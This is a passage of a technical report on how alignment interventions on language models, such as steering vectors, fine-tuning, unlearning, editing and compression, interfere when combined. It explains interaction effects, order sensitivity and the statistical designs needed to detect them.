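# Interference between alignment interventions applied to the same language model

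## Alignment properties and the ways of changing them

An alignment property is a measurable tendency that developers want a language model to have or to lack. For example, they want honesty and refusal of harmful requests, but not sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) or hazardous knowledge. An intervention is any deliberate change to a model's weights, activations or training that targets such a property.

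A team might have an open chat model with 8 billion parameters that refuses dangerous requests reasonably well, but repeats popular misconceptions and tells users they are right when they are wrong. The team wants to fix these two faults and keep the refusals. To make the model more truthful, the team can add a vector to the model's internal state while it runs. To reduce sycophancy, the team can train the model further on a few thousand sample conversations in which the assistant politely corrects the user. To maintain refusals, the team can use pairs of safe and unsafe answers that human raters have ranked. Each method works alone, but interventions sometimes fail when combined.

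Most published experiments on combining alignment interventions use open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, because most of the methods need direct access to the model's weights or activations. The results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a series of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token at each position. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes the basic layer as $x \mapsto \sigma(Wx+b)$, which multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each coordinate. The entries of $W$ and $b$ are called weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The vectors that the layers produce are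 called activations, and they vary with the prompt.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of component. Attention modules move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Neither kind replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write for layer $\ell$ as

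$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has added its part. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, normalisation.) Follow it back to the start and the stream at any layer is the original token embedding plus everything that earlier components have added.

This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which stresses two consequences. First, information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a vector inserted at layer 13 reaches every layer after it. Second, space in the stream is limited. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but halfway through a 50-layer transformer it carries information between about 100 times as many neurons (single coordinates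 of an MLP layer) as it has dimensions.

### Steering: changing the activations

Steering leaves the weights alone. The operator adds a fixed vector to the residual stream during a run, and can undo the change by leaving the vector out of the next run. The usual way to find the vector is by contrast. Run the model on texts that show the trait and on matching texts that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

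$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{trait}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{no trait}], \qquad h_\ell \;\to\; h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) built its contrasts from two-option questions. The two texts in a pair were identical except for the last letter, which selected either the sycophantic answer or the other one, so the subtraction cancelled most of what the question contributed. The researchers added the vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and gave the model the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. With $\alpha = 2$, the model called this a great idea. With $\alpha = -2$, it answered that desserts are high in sugar and fat and that it could not recommend the diet.

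Later methods keep the subtraction but change the details. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) builds a sycophancy vector from 100 questions in which the user states a false belief, each with one answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. It averages over all the tokens of the answer and applies the vector at three neighbouring layers. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), both texts of a pair end in the same token, to keep the vector from merely encoding the difference between two final words. The contrasting texts need not come from a ready-made dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", which an automatic procedure derives from a plain-language description of the trait. Two vectors labelled "sycophancy" may therefore be rather different.

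The strength $\alpha$ has to be chosen carefully, because steering too strongly degrades the model's text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 different behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of the trait typically rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell across the whole range.

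The refusal direction, a steering vector that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024, recurs throughout this literature. It is the average activation on prompts that a model refuses minus the average on matched prompts that it answers. Levine notes that in several open chat models, the activation's component along this direction predicts whether the model will refuse, and adding or subtracting the direction turns refusal on or off. Barez and colleagues caution that success with one direction does not rule out that a model also encodes refusal in other ways, across several layers and components.

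### Training: changing the weights

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares a model's possible behaviours to a landscape. In this comparison, steering diverts one path through the landscape, while fine-tuning reshapes the landscape itself for every later prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour. For a prompt $x$ with a sample answer $y$, the training program adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower

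$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which makes each token of the sample answer more probable, given the tokens before it. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same questions that had supplied their steering vectors; 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two graphics processors, against less than five minutes on one for a vector. On larger models the gap in cost matters more, and many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to narrow it. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries between them.

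Preference training starts from comparisons instead of model answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on human choices between pairs of answers, so that it gives the preferred answer a higher score $r(x,y)$. They then train the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

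The second term penalises drift from the starting model $\pi_0$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the ranked pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again using the starting model as the reference point. Ostermann and colleagues observe that RLHF often changes a model's behaviour globally when developers might have wanted a more targeted change.

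Once a team has fine-tuned a model it can treat the change as an object in its own right. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines the task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, entry by entry:

$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Adding $\tau$ back to the starting model recreates the fine-tuned one. Adding $\lambda\tau$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 applies only a fraction of the change, and a negative $\lambda$ moves the weights in the opposite direction. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general form for several task vectors from the same starting model as $\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$. This is one kind of model merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned models without further training. Task vectors are scaled and added just as steering vectors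 are, but a task vector has one entry for every weight, which means billions, and can alter every layer. A steering vector has only as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, usually thousands, and acts where the operator inserts it.

Unlearning aims to stop a trained model from showing chosen knowledge or behaviour, such as the details of making a biological weapon, without harming the rest. A common recipe uses two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain, and minimises

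$$L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda L_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta),$$

so that the model gets worse at predicting the first set while staying good at the second. "Unlearning" is an optimistic name for this. Barez and colleagues point out that such methods may suppress a behaviour and leave the knowledge beneath it in place. They contrast this with models of 6.9 billion parameters that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on data without proxies for biohazardous knowledge. Those models never acquired the knowledge, and later fine-tuning had difficulty bringing it out.

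### Directions, angles and superposition

Steering a trait with a vector makes sense if the model represents the trait as something like a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space. Adding $\phi$ to an activation $h$ strengthens the concept in the output, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ (how far $h$ extends along $\phi$) measures how strongly the concept is present. The weak version of the hypothesis covers only some concepts, while the strong version covers all of them and adds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions.

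The strong version is false as stated, since researchers have found models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that no counterexample can refute the weak version, because it is only about "some" features. They argue that the question becomes testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best illustration is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple classifiers that read the activations) could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when researchers used them to tell "my" stones from "your" stones. The model represented this information linearly, in terms of whose stones they were rather than the colours researchers had tried first.

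Lee and colleagues also point out that a feature can be readable from a model's activations without influencing its output. A successful probe is evidence only that the feature is readable. To support the claim that it influences the output, researchers have to change the activation and observe a corresponding change in the output.

If properties are directions, the angle between two of them becomes interesting, and the usual measure of it is cosine similarity:

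$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If a "truthful" vector points east and a "refusing" vector points north, a step along "truthful" causes no movement along "refusing". If the vectors are 72° apart, their cosine similarity is about 0.31, so a step of length 1 along "truthful" also moves about 0.31 along "refusing".

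A plane has only two perpendicular directions, but a network can store more than two features in it if their directions overlap. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models do this on a large scale. Levine illustrates the idea with five arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, the reading along either of them is 1.31 instead of 1. This error is tolerable as long as few features are active together.

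*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement forming in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces can hold far more features than this example suggests, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. It is less certain whether large language models store their features this way. Their individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as superposition predicts, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that such neurons can also arise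 when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

### Scoring a property

Developers measure whether an intervention worked by scoring the model's answers. A benchmark uses a fixed set of questions, often multiple-choice, and the score is either the number of answers that match the property or the average probability the model gives to those answers. For free text, developers may use a classifier, a program that sorts responses into categories such as "refused" and "complied", or ask a second language model to judge each answer against written instructions. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 to 100 separately for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompting baselines, so a judge that scored only the trait could have given high marks to answers that ignored the question.

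These numbers measure the property only indirectly, and they can give conflicting results for the same model. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice sycophancy questions, the training generalized to held-out multiple-choice questions but not to open-ended ones. Their steering vector showed roughly the reverse pattern. On multiple-choice questions, the 13B model gave the sycophantic option an average probability of 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with the sycophancy vector added, so by this measure the vector did not work. But when GPT-4 rated free-form answers for sycophancy on a scale of 1 to 10, adding a sycophancy vector raised the ratings.

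Small choices in scoring matter too. Bas and Novak treated an item as missing when the judge model refused to score it. This is reasonable, but if a judge refuses more often on harmful text, the average is more likely to leave out the worst answers.

The name of a single property can cover more than one behavior. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates agreement with a user's factual errors from agreement with a user's opinions, and tests steering vectors for each. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, a vector for one kind of sycophancy shifted the other kind about as well as its own. The vectors transferred less well in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the opinion vector shifted opinion sycophancy over a range of 59% and the factual vector shifted it over a range of only 19%. Teams that report "less sycophancy" in the Llama model therefore need to specify which kind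 they measured.

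## What it means for two interventions to interfere

A benchmark scores one property of one model, so a team has to compare scores across several versions of the model to find out whether two interventions interfere. Suppose a team applies intervention A to raise honesty and intervention B to reduce sycophancy, and the model scores lower on honesty than the team had hoped. This shortfall has at least four possible explanations, which require different remedies, but people often call any such shortfall interference.

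### Side effects, interactions, order and general damage

Suppose intervention A makes a model more honest, but the model is less honest with both A and B than with A alone. B may lower honesty by itself, a side effect the team can find by testing B alone. A and B may also weaken each other, so that A raises honesty less when B is present. This is an interaction, and it doesn't show up in tests of either intervention alone. The result may also depend on which intervention the team applied first, which is called order sensitivity. Or the two interventions may have damaged the model generally, lowering honesty along with arithmetic, reading comprehension and other abilities.

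An invented case shows how to separate the first two. The team scores honesty from 0 to 100 on four versions of the model:

| Version | Honesty |
|---|---|
| Neither intervention | 60 |
| A only | 75 |
| B only | 58 |
| A and B | 66 |

Alone, A adds 15 points and B costs 2. If the effects simply added up, the model with both would score 60 + 15 − 2 = 73. It scores 66. The interaction is the difference between the actual score and the additive prediction:

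$$I = f(A \text{ and } B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{neither}) = 66 - 75 - 58 + 60 = -7.$$

Adding B to the model that already has A lowers honesty by 9 points, from 75 to 66. B's side effect accounts for 2 of those points and the interaction for the other 7. A raises honesty by 15 points on its own but by only 8 when B is present (from 58 to 66). This 7-point reduction in A's intended effect is interference in the strict sense.

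The formula is symmetric in A and B, so it doesn't show which intervention causes the interference. It also covers only one property at a time. The team would need four more scores to learn whether A weakens B's effect on sycophancy. A positive $I$ would be bad in that case, because lower sycophancy is better.

When two interventions are applied in sequence, A then B can produce a different model from B then A, and each model has its own $I$. The order doesn't matter for some combinations. Two steering vectors inserted at the same layer give $h + \alpha v + \beta w$ in either order, and two task vectors added to the same starting weights also give the same result in either order. These interventions can still interact, because the later layers do not respond additively to their inputs. Swapping two rounds of training can produce a different model, because the second round starts from the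 weights the first one left.

The formula cannot detect general damage. A score of 66 might come from a fluent model that is somewhat less honest, or from one that has begun to have trouble following the questions. To tell these apart, the team has to measure abilities that neither intervention should affect.

Other authors use these words differently. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for testing defences of machine-learning models, uses "conflicts" for cases where combined defences weaken one another. It reserves "unintended interaction" for a single defence that changes the model's exposure to some other risk, as when training against adversarial inputs makes private data easier to extract. In this report, that is a side effect. The root-mean-square "entanglement" scores in the steering literature also measure side effects, because they summarise how far many properties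 move when a researcher steers one.

Whether two interventions interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Medical statisticians use the same formula for trials in which patients receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) points out that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. This causes problems near the top of a benchmark. If A raises a pass rate from 60% to 90% and B raises it from 60% to 85%, additivity predicts an impossible 115% for the two together, so $I$ must be negative however well they combine. If the team multiplies odds instead of adding percentages, two interventions that do not interact should reach about 97%, a result for which the additive formula gives an $I$ of −18. A paper that reports all four scores lets readers check whether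 an interaction is only a ceiling effect.

### Editing, unlearning and compression in 417 combinations

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of stacked interventions. It covers 417 combinations of ten methods of three kinds, tested mostly on Llama-3 8B.

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a trained model. Each condition had ten batches of edits, with 50 question-and-answer pairs per batch. The editing methods were ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, and MEMIT, which alters the MLP weights in a few layers so that the model returns the new answers. Edit success measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's answers match the new ones.

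The three unlearning methods were meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Gradient ascent trains the model to make hazardous text less probable. Gradient difference does the same and also trains on harmless text to preserve the model's other abilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead disturbs the activations at one layer when the input concerns the hazardous subject. The researchers scored all three on 3,260 four-option questions from the WMDP benchmark, where successful unlearning lowers accuracy to chance (0.25).

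Compression reduces the memory or compute needed to run a model. Pruning sets some weights to zero (the methods used were Wanda and SparseGPT), and quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits (GPTQ and AWQ). Compression does not target an alignment property, but nearly every deployed model is compressed in some way, so an alignment intervention is of limited use if its effects do not survive compression.

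Kolbeinsson and colleagues summarise each pair with two numbers. Let $\kappa$ be the score on one criterion, such as edit success, with 1 as the best possible value. At fixed settings,

$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(\kappa_{A \to B},\, \kappa_{B \to A}), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |\kappa_{A \to B} - \kappa_{B \to A}|.$$

Order-free error is the shortfall that remains in the better of the two orders, and order sensitivity is the gap between the two orders. (The printed formula has a minimum in place of the maximum, but the description and the reported values both fit the maximum.) For a method with adjustable strength, both numbers are also defined as areas on a plot of score against strength, with one curve for each order. Order-free error is the area above the higher curve, and order sensitivity is the area between the curves. For WMDP, where lower is better, the reported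 error is the lower of the two accuracies, so the best realistic value is about 0.25.

Compression often weakened the other interventions. LoRA edits had a success rate of 1.00 on the uncompressed model. Removing 25%, 45% or 55% of the weights with Wanda after editing lowered this to 0.87, 0.37 or 0.18, respectively. Pruning before editing gave 0.95, 0.74 and 0.68 at the same three levels. Compression also made unlearning less effective. RMU alone lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.58 to 0.29, but accuracy was still 0.45 when RMU was applied to a model that GPTQ had already quantized to 4 bits.

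No single order was best for every pair. With 4-bit AWQ, LoRA edits did better when compression came first (1.00 against 0.91). With 4-bit GPTQ, they did better when editing came first (0.58 against 0.21). In the compression-first experiments, the researchers compressed the model again after the edit or the unlearning, because most compression tools require the model to be decompressed before anyone can change it. The two orders therefore differ in the number of compressions as well as the sequence.

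These four LoRA models also show that a general benchmark can miss large differences in edit success. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with a chance score of 0.25, and the untouched model scored 0.62. The four edited and compressed models all scored between 0.57 and 0.59, but their edit success ranged from 0.21 to 1.00.

### When one order works and the other fails

The pairings of LoRA editing with the three unlearning methods are the most instructive part of the study because they show all four phenomena described above.

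| Sequence | Edit success | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| LoRA only | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Gradient ascent only | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| LoRA, then gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Gradient ascent, then LoRA | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gradient difference only | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| LoRA, then gradient difference | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
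| Gradient difference, then LoRA | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| RMU only | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| LoRA, then RMU | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| RMU, then LoRA | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

For edit success, gradient ascent with LoRA has an order-free error of 0.00 and an order sensitivity of 1.0. The combination scores perfectly on the first measure and very poorly on the second because the edits work fully if LoRA comes last and fail fully if gradient ascent comes last.

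Even the successful order damaged the model's general knowledge. Gradient ascent alone lowered the WMDP and MMLU scores by 12 points each, so it was not removing only hazardous knowledge. After LoRA, the model gave the 50 new answers, but its MMLU score had dropped to 0.36. The lower WMDP score is therefore poor evidence of unlearning, because a model that can no longer answer ordinary questions will also fail questions about pathogens.

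RMU, by contrast, combined well with editing. Edit success was 1.00 in both orders, WMDP accuracy stayed within a point of what RMU achieved alone, and MMLU stayed above 0.50. The other two editing methods also combined well with RMU, each with an order sensitivity of 0.01 for edit success.

Gradient difference is perhaps the most worrying case. Used alone, this unlearning method lowered accuracy on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, from 0.58 to 0.26. Editing unrelated facts with LoRA afterwards raised it back to 0.54, even though LoRA editing alone had lowered it slightly, to 0.56. The interaction was 0.54 − 0.26 − 0.56 + 0.58 = +0.30, which means that nearly all of the unlearning was lost. The opposite order kept WMDP accuracy low (0.30) but destroyed more than half of the edits.

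The summary metrics hide this because they pick the better order separately for each criterion. For gradient difference with LoRA, the order-free error is 0.00 on editing and 0.30 on WMDP. Both look good, but they come from different models, each made by applying the interventions in a different order. Order-free error also measures distance from a perfect score rather than from the intervention's score alone. LoRA edits scored 0.71 on rephrased questions when no other intervention was present. When LoRA was paired with RMU, the order-free error on this measure was 0.29, the same as LoRA's shortfall alone, so none of that error came from the combination. Measuring interference therefore requires the scores for each intervention alone.

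One possible reason some pairs combine much better than others is that they alter different parts of the network. In the main experiments, RMU modified layer 3 and MEMIT modified layers 4 to 8. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues repeated the test with both methods working on the same layers, the order sensitivity of edit success went from 0.01 to 0.00. They conclude that the precision of the two methods matters more than keeping their layers apart. This is reasonable for the one pair they tested, but the edited facts had nothing to do with weapons. Interventions on honesty and sycophancy may interfere more, because both concern whether a model tells the user the truth.

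Later work partly explains these failures. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) compares activations in edited models before and after further training. The edits caused limited changes, mostly from the edited layer onwards, whereas fine-tuning caused much larger changes across a wider range of layers and so can easily overwrite them. Rounding can also erase small changes. Four bits allow only 16 distinct values, so a weight that unlearning has moved slightly may round to the same value as before. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives this explanation for why most unlearning methods on Llama-2 7B lost effect at 4 bits but held up fairly well at 8. Gradient ascent survived 4-bit rounding because it had made big, destructive changes.

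Compression does not always hinder unlearning, however. In tests by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, RMU combined well with 4-bit AWQ in either order, with WMDP accuracy of 0.27 and 0.29. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports a newer method that left accuracy on hazardous questions at 24.4% in the full-precision model, 26.3% when applied to a 4-bit model, and 25.4% when the model was quantised to 8 bits after unlearning.

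### How far the results generalise

The largest order effect that Kolbeinsson and colleagues report for MEMIT combined with compression is somewhat suspect. When Wanda removed 25% of the weights, edit success was 0.70 if editing came first and 0.95 if pruning came first. MEMIT alone scored 0.89 and Wanda alone did not affect this measure, so the interaction was −0.19 in one order and +0.06 in the other. But when Wanda removed 35% of the weights, the edits-first score rose to 0.85 and the gap between the orders shrank to 0.01. It is hard to see why heavier pruning would protect edits. The gap was also 0.00 in Mistral 7B Instruct, 0.01 in Yi 1.5 9B Chat and about 0.05 in the chat version of Llama-3 8B. The reported standard error of 0.03 reflects variation between batches of facts, but something else seems to have gone wrong in the 25% test. The LoRA results are better evidence that order matters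 with pruning, because the gap persists across several pruning levels.

Combinations of three interventions are harder to plan from the results for pairs. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied Wanda (pruning), MEMIT (editing) and RMU (unlearning) to Llama-3 8B in all six possible orders. Edit success stayed between 0.93 and 0.995 in the base model but ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 in the chat model, where the order with the best edits also left the most hazardous knowledge (WMDP accuracy of 0.35). They recommend compressing first, unlearning second and editing last. In the chat model, that order produced edit success of 0.87 and WMDP accuracy of 0.31, while pruning between editing and unlearning did better on both measures (0.95 and 0.27).

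All of these models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and none of the 417 combinations involved honesty, sycophancy or refusal. The study shows that interventions that work alone can fail when combined, sometimes almost completely. Other experiments are needed to measure how often this happens with alignment properties.

### Why "no significant difference" is not clean composition

Researchers who find no interference often report that the combined model "did not differ significantly" from what they expected. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and with few questions or noisy scores, hardly any result would be surprising. A non-significant result can therefore mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*).

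Suppose each score in the invented case is the percentage of honest answers on 200 questions, with independent errors in the four versions. The standard error of A's effect is then about 4.6 points, so its gain of 15 is clearly significant. The standard error of the interaction is larger, about 6.7 points, because it combines the errors of four scores instead of two. A 95% confidence interval for $I$ runs from about −20 to +6. This includes zero, so the team could truthfully report that it found no significant interaction, but it also includes −15, the value at which B cancels A's entire benefit.

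Interactions are generally harder to detect than main effects. In the post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers a balanced experiment in which the interaction is half as large as the main effect (the average effect of a treatment over both groups). The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so its ratio of effect to error is four times smaller, and matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as much data. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. If the interaction is instead as large as the main effect, 4 times as much data is enough.

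Equivalence testing takes a large interaction as the null hypothesis, so the team needs evidence that the interaction is small. Before running the experiment, the team chooses a margin $m$, the largest interaction it would be willing to ignore. It then tests two hypotheses separately, that $I \le -m$ and that $I \ge m$. If it can reject both at the 5% level, it has evidence that the interaction is smaller than the margin in either direction. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) popularised this procedure of two one-sided tests among psychologists, and drug regulators have long relied on it. The team can reach the same decision by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for $I$ lies between $-m$ and $m$.

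The interval from 200 questions is far too wide for a margin of 3 points. If the true interaction is zero and errors are independent, the team would need more than 8,000 questions per version for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Using the same questions for all four versions can reduce that number considerably, because much of the variation comes from differences in question difficulty.

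Often a team is concerned only about a loss, so it can run a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the interval stay above $-m$, where $m$ is the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) distinguishes this test from an equivalence test and advises basing the margin on something substantive, such as a known noise floor, rather than a round number. For an honesty intervention, the margin might be the smallest loss that would make the team choose a different method. The team has to set the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards it could always find one wide enough to pass the test.

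Language-model researchers rarely state in advance how large a difference they would accept as equivalent. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had set a numerical margin beforehand. Singh also shows that matching averages can hide changes in individual answers. Of 1,707 public comparisons of a compressed model with its original, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In one experiment, two compressed versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, even though 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong between the versions and 8.5% went from wrong to right.

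The number of questions an equivalence test needs depends on how often such reversals occur. For MMLU with a typical rate of disagreement, Singh calculates 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points and 8,656 for a margin of 1 point, since halving the margin quadruples the requirement. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they give each one-sided test an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, which leaves a 60% chance that both succeed. Raising the chance that both succeed to 80% requires about 3,000 questions at the 2-point margin.

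### What a complete experiment contains

For two interventions applied in sequence, a complete design has five versions of the model: the baseline, A alone, B alone, A then B, and B then A. The interaction cannot be calculated without the baseline and both single interventions, and testing only one order may miss a total failure like that of LoRA followed by gradient ascent. The team should use the same scoring program to test every version on A's target, B's target and some unrelated abilities. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting final answers moved one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same outputs. If an intervention changes how a model formats its answers, a scorer that is sensitive to formatting could therefore show an interaction that doesn't exist.

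The team also needs to test each intervention at several strengths. Testing only one level of pruning would have made the odd result for MEMIT and Wanda look like a solid finding. Strength matters for steering too, because the expression of a trait tends to peak and then decline as the vector grows. Two vectors that work well alone may overshoot the peak together if they push the same trait, and reducing the strength of both could fix this. Testing three strengths of each intervention in both orders raises the number of versions from five to 25.

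The number of conditions to test grows quickly with the number of interventions. Five interventions that a developer can switch on or off give 32 combinations, or 326 conditions if every order counts separately. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) shows how to test fewer combinations. It studies five changes to the design and training of very small language models, with about 51 million active parameters, and covers 16 balanced combinations out of the 32, each trained with two random seeds. These changes were not alignment interventions, and each model had its changes from the start, so order did not arise. Testing only half the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, because the measured interaction of two changes also contains the joint effect of the other three.

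An initial estimate from single runs put the random variation between runs at about 0.020 nats (the unit of prediction error), but repeating the runs with different seeds showed it was about 0.0036 nats. Several interactions that had looked like noise turned out to be real. One change, a gate on the attention output, reduced the error by 0.019 nats when added to the plain model but gave no average benefit across the combinations.

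Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine, partly because the largest pairwise contrast, 0.012 nats, was below a practical bound of 0.02 even after allowing for uncertainty. That contrast is a difference between two group averages and equals half of $I$ as defined above, so $I$ is about 0.024 nats, which is over the bound. Anyone setting such a bound therefore has to specify exactly which quantity it applies to.

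## Adding several steering vectors at once

Steering vectors are the easiest alignment interventions to combine, because a team can add or remove one without changing the others. Combinations still often fail, partly because of the vectors' geometry, which the team can calculate before running the model.

### The arithmetic of a sum

Let $a$ and $b$ be steering vectors of length 1 for two traits, and let $c$ be their cosine similarity. An operator who adds both, at strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$, moves the activation by $\alpha a + \beta b$. The push along each direction is

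$$a \cdot (\alpha a + \beta b) = \alpha + \beta c, \qquad b \cdot (\alpha a + \beta b) = \beta + \alpha c.$$

If $c$ is zero, each trait gets the push the operator intended. If $c$ is negative, the vectors partly cancel each other, and if it is positive, both traits get a larger push than intended.

Real steering vectors can be far from perpendicular. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the angles between vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". The table shows what these values imply when the operator adds both vectors in a pair at equal strength.

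| Pair | Cosine | Push along each trait at strength 1 | Strength that restores a push of 1 | Total displacement at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Perpendicular vectors | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.17 |

Steering toward concise and expert answers together leaves only 55% of the intended push along each direction. The operator can restore the rest by raising both strengths to $1/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors, but the activation then moves a total distance of $\sqrt{2/(1+c)}$, which grows without limit as the vectors approach opposite directions. Steering toward casual and empathetic answers together produces 1.46 times the intended push along each direction, which may overshoot the strength at which expression of a trait peaks.

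The combined effect of steering vectors depends on their lengths as well as the angles between them. Subtracting average activations can produce vectors of different lengths. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest of their personality-trait vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. If $a$ has length 1 and $b$ is perpendicular to it with length 2.8, their sum points 20° away from $b$ and 70° away from $a$, so it mostly steers the model toward trait $b$. If instead the cosine between them were −0.45, the push along $a$ would be 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, and the sum would steer the model away from trait $a$, even though the operator was trying to add it. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes the imbalance in length but leaves the angles unchanged.

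The total displacement also grows with the number of vectors. For $n$ unit vectors with the same cosine $c$ between every pair, the sum has length $\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c}$. Four perpendicular vectors move the activation by 2, and four vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.46 move it by 3.1. Large displacements make text incoherent, so many researchers average the vectors instead of summing them. Averaging four perpendicular vectors reduces the displacement to 0.5, but it also cuts each vector's contribution to a quarter. Switching from a sum to an average therefore changes the steering strength as well as the method, which complicates comparisons in this literature.

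This arithmetic applies only to the layer where the operator adds the vectors. It does not show whether a cosine near zero between two vectors predicts that their behaviours will combine without interference.

### From five behaviours to 36 styles

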